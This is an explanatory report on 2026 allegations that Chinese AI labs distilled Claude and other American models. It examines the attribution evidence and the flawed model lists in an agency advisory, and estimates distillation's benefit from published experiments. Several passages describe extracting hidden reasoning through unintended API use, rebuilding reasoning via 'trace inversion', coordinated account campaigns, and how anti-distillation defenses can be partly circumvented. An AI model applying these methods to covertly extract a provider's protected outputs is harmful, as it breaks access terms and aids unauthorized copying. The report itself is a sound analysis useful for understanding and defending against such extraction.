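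Anthropic's evidence on the first point is fairly specific. It compared network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and found metadata matching the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also checked the timing of the requests against the company's published product plans. Anthropic claims high confidence in all three attributions. Outsiders can't check this, but if Anthropic had invented these details, the people concerned could easily rebut them.

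Traffic from Alibaba is harder to attribute. The company runs a large cloud computing business, so an address on its network may belong to a customer, and addresses alone cannot tie the traffic to the Qwen team. Intermediaries that resell access create a similar problem because many people use the same one. SCSP notes that the presence of an intermediary does not prove that all of its customers are distilling.

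The second point, that the labs trained on the answers, is harder to establish. Engineers at Chinese companies also use Claude to write code. If MiniMax had 500 engineers, each running a coding agent that sent Claude 500 requests a day, they would reach 13 million exchanges in 52 working days without training on any of them. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop software internally. Other exchanges may have been customer service. ClawBeat's summary of the September report mentions companies that passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of misusing their users' data.

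Volume is therefore poor evidence of training, and the content of the requests is better. Anthropic gives the example of a data analysis instruction that looks harmless by itself but arrived in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Engineers solving their own problems do not send requests in that pattern. Requests to grade answers against a list of criteria are also hard to explain as everyday office work, although a lab might use them to evaluate a finished model rather than train a new one.

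When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is more ambiguous than Anthropic suggests, because both a lab collecting training data and programmers who prefer the newest tool would switch quickly.

This evidence makes it very likely that some of these labs trained on Claude's outputs, but the counts are only a rough upper limit on how many exchanges they used for training. DeepSeek's full count of 150,000 exchanges is much smaller than MiniMax's 13 million, but it would be a large addition to the few thousand worked examples with which DeepSeek began R1's fine-tuning.

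Anthropic has a clear commercial interest because it competes with these labs. In its February announcement, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip sales to China. It attributes fast Chinese progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models, and rejects the view that this progress shows export controls to be ineffective.

### The advisory's model lists

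The agencies list the American models that each Chinese company allegedly distilled. For DeepSeek they list twelve, which it supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve came out after the first versions of R1 and V3, and several came out after mid-2025.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Before the first R1 (20 January 2025)? | Before R1-0528 (28 May 2025)? | Before V3.2 (1 December 2025)? |
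|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | no | by six days | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no | yes |

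The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI models. They could refer to GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

The agencies may mean later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 throughout 2025, and V3.2 came out late enough to have used every model on the list. This reading would make the V3 claim possible, but it contradicts the agencies' own dates, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025. It would not make the R1 claim possible, because the agencies describe R1 as released in early 2025, when only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one more of the listed models were available. Even the revised R1 of May 2025 appeared before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

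The other lists have similar faults. According to the agencies, MiniMax improved its M2 model with data from Gemini 3 Pro, but it released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax could have used that data for M2.1 or M2.5. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, the official name and nickname of the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on them.

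The agencies most likely merged records from different years into one list per company and attached the names of the best-known models. Such an error does not refute the underlying records, but it means the lists cannot show which outputs went into which model. The lists also give almost no support to the most important claim for the history of Chinese AI, that R1 depended on American reasoning models.

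The claim about Kimi K3 fits the release dates better, but barely. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. A lab can't pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in a few weeks, so Moonshot must have used any Fable data in the last stages of training, unless it had access to Fable 5 before its release.

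The agencies also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is small. Even ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the total, at the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. If they mean what American companies spent developing the models that produced the data, the omission is enormous, but a follower's accounts never include the cost of its predecessors' research.

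The advisory's most important claim is that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, without comparing either with the companies' other work. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. This comparison shows that a large token count alone does not make distillation the core of a company's strategy. The data could still have been important, because labs use distilled data in later stages of training, where much smaller amounts matter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that Anthropic's figures do not measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector.

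### Replies from the companies and the Chinese government

The accused companies have mostly not responded. DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. None of the three labs that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters or to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). DeepSeek's statement to the referees of *Nature* remains the most specific denial, but it covers the copying of OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1 and does not address Claude.

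On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use to learn from one another, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

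Two defences are mixed together here, that the allegations are untrue and that the conduct is normal. The second doesn't support the first, because a lab that had not done it would not need to argue that everyone does. It also doesn't address whether the labs had permission. The Fudan University article cites Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley developed in 2023 with data from OpenAI's GPT models or from conversations with them. These examples show that the technique isn't specifically Chinese, but the American complaint is also about false identities and broken terms of service.

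The charge of a double standard is stronger against the companies. According to the same article, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Elon Musk made the same comparison when Anthropic complained in February. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's moral position, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese labs depend on Claude.

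Fudan's article also argues that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot transfer architecture or efficient engineering, where Chinese labs have made many of their advances. That is true, and DeepSeek's latent attention is a good example. This argument counters the claim that Chinese progress is mere copying, which the agencies come close to making, but not the narrower claim that skills such as agentic coding came partly from Claude.

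At private meetings in Chengdu in July, before the September advisory, the US Commerce Department warned Chinese regulators that some collection of outputs could amount to intellectual property theft, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. A US official said the Chinese side was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

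### Chinese papers that name their American sources

The Reuters investigation is useful because it does not depend on the American companies' logs. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In some of the papers, Chinese researchers say which American models they used and what they used them for.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in November 2024 that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. OpenAI had announced o1 two months earlier and hid its raw reasoning, but this did not stop outsiders from using its answers. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent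 on other people's breakthroughs.

Alibaba researchers described a more systematic procedure in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such work. None of the three institutions responded to Reuters.

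These papers prove that Chinese researchers trained models on American outputs, which the logs cannot prove. But they concern experiments and small models, and none of the three shows that a flagship such as Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3 was trained on the outputs of GPT or Claude. The researchers did not conceal the practice, which suggests that Chinese researchers regarded it as ordinary in 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's paper is the most telling, since Alibaba is one of the accused companies and the work supported its own model family.

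An earlier Reuters review found the same practice in military research. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that more than 80 papers and patents by researchers at military and security-linked institutions describe using outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic systems.

According to the November investigation, Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not tell companies to distil American models. The agencies' remark about government awareness may be based only on this policy of shrinking large models for factories, which applies equally to a Chinese company's own models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distilling American models is attractive because the model answers a difficult question once and a Chinese team can reuse the answer many times.

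People with direct knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP's analysts, who want tougher measures against distillation, acknowledge that Chinese labs have also made real engineering gains and that benchmark results can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

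### Models that give the wrong name

Outsiders can also examine the models for traces of their training data. The best-known trace is when a model misidentifies itself. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Users have since posted examples of Chinese models calling themselves Claude. These are mostly screenshots, which don't show how often a model makes the mistake or what instructions it had received.

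When asked for its name or maker, a language model continues with whatever usually follows such a question in its training data. A lab that trained on ChatGPT's answers without removing the sentences in which ChatGPT names itself would produce a model that calls itself ChatGPT. But a model trained only on web pages could make the same mistake, because people have posted many chatbot conversations since late 2022, and "I am ChatGPT" would appear in its training data far more often than the name of a new Chinese product. In *Nature*, DeepSeek likewise attributed the OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining data to web pages.

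American models have also misidentified themselves. In December 2023, users who wrote to Google's Gemini Pro in Chinese found that it sometimes claimed to be Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. Few people concluded that Google had distilled a Baidu model. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's training data included Chinese web pages that quoted Wenxin's answers.

A model's wrong name for itself is therefore only weak evidence that it was trained directly on another model's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of models trained directly on ChatGPT's answers would call themselves ChatGPT, as would 40% of models exposed to those answers only through web text. If the two kinds of training were equally likely beforehand, the mistake would raise the probability of direct training from 50% to 60%. A correct name is equally weak evidence against direct training, because any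 lab can teach its model a name with a few hundred examples.

Writing style is harder to clean up. In mid-2025 the developer Sam Paech, who tests the writing of language models, compared the words and phrases that different models overuse and found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 resembled Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier R1 had resembled OpenAI's models. This is consistent with the advisory, which lists the Gemini 2.5 previews among DeepSeek's sources. The timing also fits, since Google released those previews about a month before R1-0528 came out. Such a sudden shift towards one model between versions is hard to attribute to the web, which changes slowly. Style is weak evidence about capability, however, because a few thousand examples can change how a model writes.

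A planted pattern would be better evidence than name or style. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. If a company instead gave only those accounts a harmless oddity, such as an invented fact, and the oddity later appeared in a Chinese model, the web could not be the source.

### American answers to value surveys

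Chinese models also resemble American ones in their answers to moral questions, even though the Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and the American ones included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama.

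The first questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and authority, and respondents rate how well each describes them. The researchers had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. They took 19 questions from the second, the World Values Survey, on whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. Each model answered each survey 20 times under each set of conditions, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

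To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues first adjusted each respondent's ratings so that they averaged zero, which removes any tendency to give high or low ratings to everything. They then treated the ratings as two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the two respondents have the same priorities, 0 if their priorities are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model's adjusted ratings on three questions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A person with ratings of 1, 0 and −1 has a similarity to the model of 1.5 / (1.22 × 1.41), or 0.87. A person with ratings of 0, 1 and −1 has a similarity of 0.

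All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was on average about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was about 0.315 for American-made models and 0.285 for Chinese-made ones, a difference of only about 10%. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, country of origin made no detectable difference in the main analysis. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling the models that they were from China shifted their answers only slightly towards those of the Chinese respondents.

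A few topics account for much of the pattern. Models and Americans rated statements about caring for others highly, while Chinese respondents rated them as only average. Models and Americans also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models on average rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

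The study has some weaknesses. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so that survey distinguishes the two populations poorly. Five models, including DeepSeek-V2, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4, always refused some questions on the other survey, and the researchers left them out of its main analysis.

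Haslett and colleagues mention distillation as a possible cause, since a student model might absorb its teacher's values along with its skills, but they think ordinary training is more likely. About half the text on the web is in English, and developers everywhere train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, a standard that Anthropic researchers proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021). Training a model to avoid harm would raise its ratings for care, whichever country it comes from.

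The ages of the models support this explanation. Two of the ten Chinese models, Baichuan2 and Yi-34B, date from 2023, while the agencies say the distillation campaigns began in late 2024. Both models lean towards American answers, as the other eight do. They could have learned from ChatGPT in smaller ways, since many developers fine-tuned on its answers in 2023, but the later industrial-scale campaigns can't explain their values.

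An earlier study that Haslett and colleagues discuss found that the American models GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while Zhipu's ChatGLM-2 and Baidu's Ernie expressed collectivist ones. If both studies are right, Chinese models may have become more American between 2023 and 2025. But the earlier study included only two models from each country and compared them with a single group of 30 Chinese students.

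Comparing successive models from one lab would be more informative. The share of English on the web and the usual fine-tuning methods change gradually, so if a lab's models suddenly moved towards Claude's answers during an alleged campaign, the shift would be hard to explain unless the lab had trained on Claude's outputs.

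## How much distillation adds to a model

The access logs make it very likely that some Chinese labs trained on Claude's answers, but they don't show how much this improved the labs' models. In experiments, small models trained on a stronger model's reasoning often gain tens of percentage points on mathematics and programming tests. A lab that already runs its own large-scale reinforcement learning has less to gain. A rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates puts the benefit at a few months of progress.

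### Learning from probabilities and from text

In the distillation technique that Hinton and two Google colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns from the full set of probabilities that a teacher model produces. For a language model, these are the probabilities of every possible next token. Most people now also use the word distillation for training on text that the teacher wrote, which Nathan Lambert describes as a form of synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He points out that Chinese labs can't use the 2015 method on Claude or GPT because the companies that sell access don't reveal these probabilities in full.

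After the text "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives each possible next word a probability p, and the student gives it a probability q. Each training step changes the student's score for a word in proportion to p − q. If the student sees only the word the teacher wrote, p counts as 1 for that word and 0 for all others.

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | Change from the probabilities | Change from the written word "Canberra" |
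|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

Training on the teacher's written answers and training on its probabilities both push the student towards Canberra, but a single written answer doesn't show how likely the teacher was to answer Sydney. Many answers together do. If the teacher answers 100 times and writes Canberra 90 times, Sydney eight times and Melbourne twice, the average change to the student is the same as from training on probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. A lab without access to the probabilities can therefore teach its student the same thing with more text.

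### Why reasoning traces are valuable

A student model learns much less from a teacher's final answers than from its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months and wants to know how far he will drive in nine years. A student that sees only the question and the answer, 999,000, has to learn to get from one to the other in a single step, and many wrong rules would produce the same number. The teacher's reasoning supplies the steps in between. A year has three four-month periods, 37,000 × 3 is 111,000, and 111,000 × 9 is 999,000. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, and similar steps occur in thousands of other problems.

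Distillation gives American companies a commercial reason to hide their models' raw reasoning. Lambert thinks fear of it is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces. Hiding the traces is only a partial defence. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that labs get the reasoning out by using the API in ways its owner did not intend. He thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning, and that training on it is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude. Allouah and colleagues also describe trace inversion, in which researchers train a separate model to rebuild detailed reasoning from the summary and answer that a customer can see.

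### Where distilled data enters training

Developers use this data in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more carefully chosen text. Both stages train the model to predict the next token, so the method works the same way whoever wrote the text.

RL is different, because the model learns from attempts that it wrote itself. In GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, the effect of an attempt depends on ρ, the probability that the model in training would write the attempt divided by the probability that its actual writer would. If Claude wrote the attempt, the lab doesn't know Claude's probability, and the attempt would be of little use even if it did. For example, if Claude would write a certain solution once in a thousand tries and the model in training would write it once in a billion, ρ is one millionth and the model learns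 almost nothing from the solution.

Claude can still help with RL indirectly, by writing tasks or grading the student model's attempts, as Anthropic says it did for DeepSeek. Lambert doubts that this helps much, because he considers graders in RL messy and thinks Chinese labs can't afford to use the strongest models this way.

The cost is less of an obstacle than he suggests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a lab gave its model a million problems and had Fable grade 16 attempts at each, with 5,000 tokens per attempt, Fable would read 80 billion tokens for $800,000, and its verdicts would cost somewhat more. That is several times what DeepSeek spent on R1's training after V3, but a company that can train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters could afford it. Getting access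 would be harder than finding the money. If each attempt needed its own request, the lab would send 16 million requests, about as many as Anthropic attributed to three labs together in February.

In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student model writes its own answers, and the probabilities the teacher model assigns to each token show where the student went wrong. Labs can do this with their own models or with open-weight ones, but an ordinary Claude account doesn't provide these probabilities.

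### Experiments with small students

Allouah and colleagues tested how much a small model learns from commercial ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on traces from three American models and compared it with a version trained only on questions and final answers. The traces are mostly summaries of the models' actual reasoning. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

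| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

On GSM8K, the traces raised the score from under 1% to over 50%. On MATH, they added only one to five points over training on questions and answers alone. The MATH problems are harder and probably require more than a model of this size can learn from a few thousand examples.

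The GSM8K gain also overstates how much mathematics the student learned. Meta reports about 78% on GSM8K for its own chat version of the same model, so a 3-billion-parameter network can reach that score without distillation from Claude. The fine-tuning must partly have taught the student to work in steps and present its answer in the expected form.

The choice of teacher made little difference. In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Its students reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, matching the students of the commercial models. At this size, the student seems to limit the result more than the teacher does.

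Larger student models gain more from distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen models on 800,000 examples from R1, about 4 billion tokens. It also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, and its January 2025 preprint compares the two approaches. Epoch AI, which compiled the distilled models' scores, describes them as trained on R1's output probabilities, but DeepSeek used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on R1's written traces. A customer of a commercial model could do the same if its traces were visible.

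| Model | Source of its reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Own training | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B | RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 14B | R1's traces | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | R1's traces | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | R1's traces | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models provide the most direct comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning (RL) alone. The distilled model scored about 26 points higher on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, and seven points higher on the science questions in GPQA. Labs have greatly improved their RL since that early run, so the difference would probably be smaller today.

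A capable model may need few examples to benefit from distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 5,000 selected o1 answers in two languages, and reported that it then beat o1-preview on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's earlier training had already covered a lot of mathematics, and the examples mainly trained it to reason at length. The result covers only competition mathematics.

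### Choosing a teacher

A higher-scoring model can be a worse teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes good reasoning data. Most of them fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 generated examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scores 8 to 23 points higher on several of the tests. The fine-tuned model averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests when trained on QwQ's mathematics traces, compared with 64.8% for R1's and 49.0% for those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

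The choice of questions mattered even more. Students trained on the best and worst sources of programming questions scored 17 points apart. But removing traces with doubtful answers did not significantly improve results, which suggests the students learned the way of reasoning more than the particular answers.

With the best recipe and 1.2 million examples, the student's average over 12 tests rose from 24% to 55%. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 8% to 53%. An earlier dataset of similar size from the same project had reached only 39% on AIME 2025, so the details of the recipe accounted for 14 points. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the student's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%, though both scores are probably close to guessing.

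Chinese labs may not need the newest Claude model. Lambert observes that teams building the best fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest teacher models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. He adds that open models may be easier to distil. A lab that lost access to Claude would still have QwQ, R1 and their successors, though those models may owe some of their abilities to American ones.

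### From small students to frontier models

These experiments give only a rough idea of what Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 could gain. The small students had done little or no RL for reasoning, so the teacher supplied almost everything they learned about it. A lab like Moonshot can generate traces with its own earlier reasoning models. On the other hand, a student with trillions of parameters would lose much less of the teacher's ability than a 7-billion-parameter one. For such a lab, the gain depends mainly on how far ahead the teacher is, and the best American models are now only months ahead on most tasks.

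Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into smaller models gave a several-fold saving in pretraining compute on GPQA and a far larger one on MATH, but results on single benchmarks overstate the gain. Over a broad range of tasks, it guesses, with low confidence, that the saving is several-fold but not tenfold. Its evidence includes the mini models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. These are plausibly several times smaller, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

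The formula for the lag between a rich lab and a poor one converts such a saving into time. If effective computing power grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a threefold saving is worth log 3 / log 24, or 0.35 years, which is about four months. A fivefold saving is worth six months. These figures are estimates of how much distillation contributes to d, the extra time Chinese labs would need without American releases. They are probably too high, because they assume that a lab cut off from American models would find no other source of data.

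### Making answers harder to learn from

American companies could also try to alter their answers so that students learn less from them. Allouah and colleagues tested two such defences. Antidistillation sampling, by Savani and colleagues, steers the teacher away from wording that would be most useful to a student. The other defence, their own, combines the teacher's probability T for each token with a small model's probability S:

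new probability ∝ T^(1 − γ) × S^γ

On GSM8K, γ was 0.65. If the teacher gives the better of two words a probability of 0.9 and the small model gives it 0.1, the combined probability is only 0.34. The defended teacher is therefore harder to learn from, but it also makes more mistakes.

Antidistillation sampling cut the GSM8K score of a student that weighted all examples equally from about 57% to 34%, while the teacher's own accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. Allouah and colleagues then let the student weight its examples by exp(0.5v), where v estimates how much an example would reduce the student's errors on other problems. An example with v = 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one with v = 0. With this weighting, the student reached 52%. The defence therefore lowered the teacher's accuracy by five points for every customer, including those who weren't distilling, but lowered the score of a distiller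 who weighted examples this way by only about five points. The other defence performed similarly and used less computing time.

### How much data the accusations amount to

Any comparison of the alleged exchanges with the amounts of data that labs use depends on the number of tokens per exchange. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. In September, American agencies spoke of billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, which suggests closer to 1,000 per exchange.

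Both figures could be right for programming tasks, where a model takes many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 exchanges, each of which adds 1,000 new tokens and resends the whole conversation. The average exchange then contains 25,500 tokens, of which 1,000 are new. The table gives the totals, in billions of tokens, for three assumptions.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
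|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| All campaigns in Anthropic's September report | 200 million | 200 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. On the lowest assumption, 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's exchanges would be less than 0.1% of that, and even the September total would be only 1.4%. Fine-tuning needs much less data. R1's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped to build, used a supervised fine-tuning set of 20 billion. Even on the lowest assumption, MiniMax's exchanges could have supplied three times as many tokens as R1's set.

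Lambert estimates that a typical supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set has around a million prompts. If each exchange were a separate example, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make 13 such sets, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would make about a seventh of one. If each programming task took 50 exchanges, MiniMax would have 260,000 tasks, or about a quarter of a set. If MiniMax's engineers made many of the requests in their daily work, it would have even fewer training examples.

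Lambert thinks MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough exchanges to meaningfully improve their models' later training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next model. The Shanghai Jiao Tong result shows that much smaller datasets can have a large effect, but it dates from 2024, when good reasoning traces were rare. Since January 2025, any lab has been able to generate them with R1.

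### Disagreement over how much it matters

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that American officials and AI labs have long attributed China's rapid progress to distillation. One official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Several researchers who use the technique disagree.

Lambert accepts that distilled data helps a lab enter a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect a frontier model's solutions to such problems and use them for a first round of SFT. It would then have to generate and filter more data and do extensive RL before its model came close to GLM-5.2 or K3. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before labs scaled up RL, when SFT accounted for a larger share of a model's improvement.

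Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains models on other models' outputs, argues that the large gains come from RL with answers a computer can check, and that distilled data only gives RL a starting point. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without one. A lab could also have its model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the correct attempts, though this wastes computing power. In his experience, getting the first successes is usually easier than building varied training tasks that the model can't cheat on, which a lab has to do itself.

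Data that only starts the process can still be important. If distilled examples raise a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a group of its attempts is nearly a hundred times as likely to include a correct one it can learn from. The benefit is much larger for new tasks than for tasks the model can already do sometimes, where it is small. Distillation therefore probably matters most for the skills that Anthropic says the labs sought, such as long programming tasks with tools, and least for mathematics, where every lab already has a starting point.

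How much a lab would lose without Claude also depends on what it could use instead. American labs buy similar data from human experts through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Millidge describes this as distilling from humans, and thinks China has enough experts to do the same. He suspects Chinese labs prefer American models because they are far cheaper and less trouble than people.

Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects), visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026. He found no full-fledged Chinese industry selling such data, and one team told his group that the vendors it had tried were poor. He thinks independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil out of desperation. Labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen team, need distillation less because they can use data from the rest of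 the business. Xu expects a Chinese data industry to appear if labs want one, since it requires little capital or technology. Losing access to American models would then be a temporary setback for some labs.

Later accusations count against part of this theory. Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught the labs inside large companies, but Anthropic has since named Xiaomi and accused Alibaba of far more exchanges with Claude than it has attributed to anyone else. Alibaba may still need the data less than Moonshot does, since a rich company can afford to collect data of modest value. But its business data evidently did not replace Claude's answers, since online shopping records contain few examples of how to repair a large program.

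Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic and American officials want tighter controls on China, while Lambert and Millidge build models with synthetic data and would suffer if governments restricted it. The experiments suggest that Lambert and Millidge are closer to the truth about established skills. For new skills, American models probably save Chinese labs considerable time and money, although no published experiment measures this at the frontier.

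### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation.

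A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot had therefore trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", which was "Guinness World Record stuff". But Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the model off for all customers. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access began to return on 1 July.

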